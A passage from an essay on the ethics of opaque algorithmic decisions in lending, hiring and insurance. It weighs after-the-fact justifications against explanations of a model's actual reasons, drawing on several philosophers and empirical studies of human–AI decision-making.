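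Both remarks make operative reasons relevant again, because whether a lottery or a biased model produced the queue, and whether race affected it, are facts about how the queue came about. The hospital therefore can't justify Tom's place without learning something about how the software works. But ruling out a few forbidden factors is easier than identifying every factor that mattered, so the proposal is still much less demanding than a full explanation.

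### A refusal that nobody could fault

Suppose a woman applies for a loan with monthly repayments larger than what she has left after rent and existing debts. The lender's model rejects her application because her oldest account is only a year old. The lender doesn't know that this was the reason, but it can show her that she couldn't afford the repayments, and any careful lender would have refused the loan.

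She had no right to the loan, it would have harmed her, and she can check the figures herself. If the lender told her about the account instead, she would have to trust its description of what the model did, and she might conclude that she only needed to wait. American law would still entitle her to know the factors the model scored, but it is hard to say what moral complaint she has left.

A human lender might not have served her better. Babic and colleagues, like the philosophers Peters criticizes, point out that human motives are opaque too, and that even a judge may not know the true causes of a ruling.

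The argument is weaker for applicants near the cut-off. The lender could justify either granting or refusing many of those loans, so its justification for refusing one applicant doesn't explain why another with a similar file got a loan. That justification also doesn't defeat the claim of someone the lender refused because of race, just as a good reason found later didn't defeat Christine McKennon's claim.

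Babic and colleagues themselves warn that a justification can become an "opiate for the masses", meant only to placate people. They think people have the strongest claim to a justification when a decision concerns scarce resources or has severe consequences. Reasonable people often disagree about such decisions, so it is easy to write a plausible case for either side.

### What the decision-maker needs to know

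A justification found only after a decision doesn't help the person who has to make it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with Herbert, a manager whose company uses software to recommend job candidates. The software recommends excluding April because it is biased against Black women. It is officially accredited, so Herbert has no reason to suspect bias, and he follows the recommendation.

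On this view, Herbert is morally responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, because people are responsible for an action only under descriptions they were in a position to know applied to it. Similarly, someone who flips a switch and electrocutes a neighbour through a freak fault is responsible for turning on the light, but not directly responsible for the harm.

Herbert is in a worse position if he disagrees with the software. Suppose he has read the applications and put April in his top three, but the software leaves her out. The software may be biased, or its recommendation may reflect a pattern in which people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. He can't tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary. If he follows the software only when he already agrees with it, the company gains little by using it. Baum and colleagues conclude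 that in many such cases Herbert needs to know the software's reasons when he decides, meaning the considerations that actually contributed to its recommendation.

Defenders of justifiability could reply that Herbert can make a good case for April from her file. But he can't weigh that case against a consideration he hasn't seen. He might do better to look at how often the software has been right. Baum and colleagues accept that this would sometimes help, but point out that it is hard to establish who the best candidate was.

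Their view awkwardly implies that a company could protect its managers from blame by buying software that nobody understands. They can partly avoid this implication, because people may be indirectly responsible for harm that results from their own culpable ignorance. They also limit their claim to moral responsibility and leave legal liability open. An organization may well be to blame for putting Herbert in this position even if Herbert is not to blame.

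### Good software, worse decisions

The proposal relies on systems being reliable, but a reliable system doesn't guarantee good decisions when a person makes the final choice. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Those working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Others could revise their answers after seeing advice from software that was 86% accurate, but they were right only 53.9% of the time because they usually kept their own answer when the software disagreed.

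People can also trust software too much. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with the help of software. Recruiters whose software was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose software was 75% accurate.

These results show that accurate advice can fail to help, but not that explanations would fix the problem. Buijsman concedes that the usual explanations, such as a list of the most important factors, have made little or no difference to how well people do. He suspects they don't give people real understanding. Explanations worked better in a few studies where researchers had designed them to make a particular task easier to check.

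His more useful suggestion is to keep opaque software out of refusals. He describes a health insurer whose software automatically approves and pays straightforward claims. An employee decides the rest without the software's help, and pays a sizeable share of them. This is nearly the reverse of what the patients allege about Cigna, because this insurer's software can only approve claims, and a person who has considered the claim can give the reason for any refusal.

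A lender could do the same with loans. Its officers would know that the software had not approved the applications they were reviewing, which might incline them to refuse. To counter this, the lender could mix in some applications that the software would have approved. It would need more staff, but it could give a refused applicant an officer's reason without having to explain the software.

### Values that nobody chose

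Herbert lacked facts about the software, whereas Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, is more concerned with values. Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter who wants a balance of men and women, sometimes puts specialist skills first, and is wary of workaholics. Her software ranks the applicants, but she can't see exactly how it weighs experience against education, or what it does about gender balance. If she follows the ranking, her choice will reflect priorities she has never considered.

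Zeiser calls this an "attributability gap". Susan made the decision, but the value judgements behind it are not hers. For them to be hers, she must have known and endorsed the priorities built into the software. It isn't enough that they match her own by luck. Software that only supplies information can cause a milder version of the problem, since its developers had to decide such things as which data to collect and whether to apply a standard of fairness.

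This is a good objection to relying on late justifications. Susan could easily find something to praise in the top candidate, but that wouldn't make the software's priorities her own. But an organization can do more about this than Susan can. Before a lender uses a model, its managers could decide how many reliable borrowers they would turn away to avoid one default, set the cut-off accordingly and record why. That value judgement would then be the lender's own, even if nobody could explain an individual score. Zeiser recommends adjustable software for a similar reason, and suggests that ownership may come in degrees.

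### Who gets the blame

One argument for the justifiability proposal is that explanations may misdirect blame. People tend to blame someone who acts for bad reasons, so Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, suspect that people will blame software that appears to give its reasons and pay less attention to the company that designed it.

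An explanation can also shift blame to the applicant. "You would have got the loan with a higher income" suggests that the applicant controlled the result, even if they had no way to earn more. Companies could encourage both mistakes on purpose.

The evidence for this is indirect. Other researchers have found that people blame AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges, but Lima and colleagues did not test whether explanations increase that blame. They recommend building models that people can understand from the start, and recording the human choices behind a system from the day someone commissions it.

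A lender that follows Babic, Cohen and Savulescu would have a person write and sign the justification, which makes it harder to blame the software. If the lender's chatbot wrote "I declined your application because", the software would again be easier to blame, whether the chatbot went on to give an explanation or a justification.

### Taking responsibility

Suppose the lender tested its model carefully, but the model still refused a good applicant because of an error nobody could have foreseen. The lender can't justify the refusal, though it may not be at fault either. Enoch (2012), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, suggests that it could still take responsibility for the error.

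People are responsible for their own actions whether or not they accept it. At the other extreme, nobody alive today can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves just by announcing that they are. Enoch is interested in the cases in between, such as the actions of a person's young children or country, and the consequences of a person's own actions that they couldn't control. He argues that people are not responsible for these at first, but can make themselves responsible by an act of will, and may have a moral duty to do so.

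Enoch's examples concern individuals, but a model's unforeseeable errors seem to fit this middle area fairly well. The lender could apologize, reconsider the application and pay for any loss without pretending it had a reason for the refusal. In the same way, a parent can take responsibility for a broken window without acquiring the child's reason for throwing the rock.

The lender could also abuse the gesture of taking responsibility. If it never tested the model, it is already at fault, and the gesture would make an admission of fault look like generosity. Accepting responsibility too quickly might also discourage people from asking whether the company that built the model was to blame.

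### Living up to a stated reason

A reason that was false when someone gave it can still shape what they do next, because people tend to live up to the reasons they state. Peters attributes this partly to social pressure, since people expect to be criticized for inconsistency. For example, if a recruiter rejects someone for lack of experience and soon afterwards makes a decision that contradicts that reason, others will criticize the recruiter.

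Some follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments support this. When researchers showed people the same two faces again, those who had explained a choice they never made tended to choose the face they had defended. In another experiment, changes in people's political opinions lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for them.

An explanation tool doesn't change the model it describes. Suppose a tool reports that a model predicted a prisoner would reoffend because of the prisoner's age, when the model actually used ethnicity. A human official who had given age as the reason might start to rely on it, but the tool can't make the model do so, and the report will stay wrong until a programmer intervenes.

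Suppose two lenders, Ashdown and Birch, have each told a refused applicant that the reason was "unstable income", although neither had considered income stability. Birch changes nothing, and a week later its model approves someone who has had five employers in three years.

Ashdown defines unstable income as four or more employers in three years, publishes the rule and changes its software to apply it to everyone. It then checks last year's 1,000 refusals and finds that only 100 met that definition. It reconsiders the other 900 unless it has another reason to refuse them that it is willing to apply to everyone. It also checks the loans it granted and finds 200 borrowers who would have failed the rule.

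Ashdown now bases decisions on "unstable income", which was only a phrase in a letter at Birch, so future applicants can plan for that reason and dispute it. Ashdown can also use it to decide the 100 old cases again, though it can't claim that the original refusals were based on it. But the 200 loans are strong evidence that Ashdown was not following this rule last year. It is therefore doubtful that Ashdown would have refused the first applicant for unstable income, and that applicant has a fair argument for the same treatment as the people who got loans.

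Organizations also find it harder than individuals to keep such a commitment. A person can try to be consistent, but Ashdown had to change its software. Peters points out that forcing a complex model to follow its simple explanations could reduce the accuracy that made it worth using. Organizations also face less social pressure to be consistent. A recruiter's colleagues may notice an inconsistency, but Birch's applicants see only their own letters, so only an auditor with access to the files could catch Birch.

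Even a rule that Ashdown applies to everyone may be a bad one. Ashdown could now be turning away agency nurses who change employers often but always pay their debts, because a manager once needed a reason to put in a letter. Ashdown still has to justify the rule, and it can use the 200 borrowers to test it. If they have repaid their loans as reliably as everyone else, Ashdown should drop the rule.
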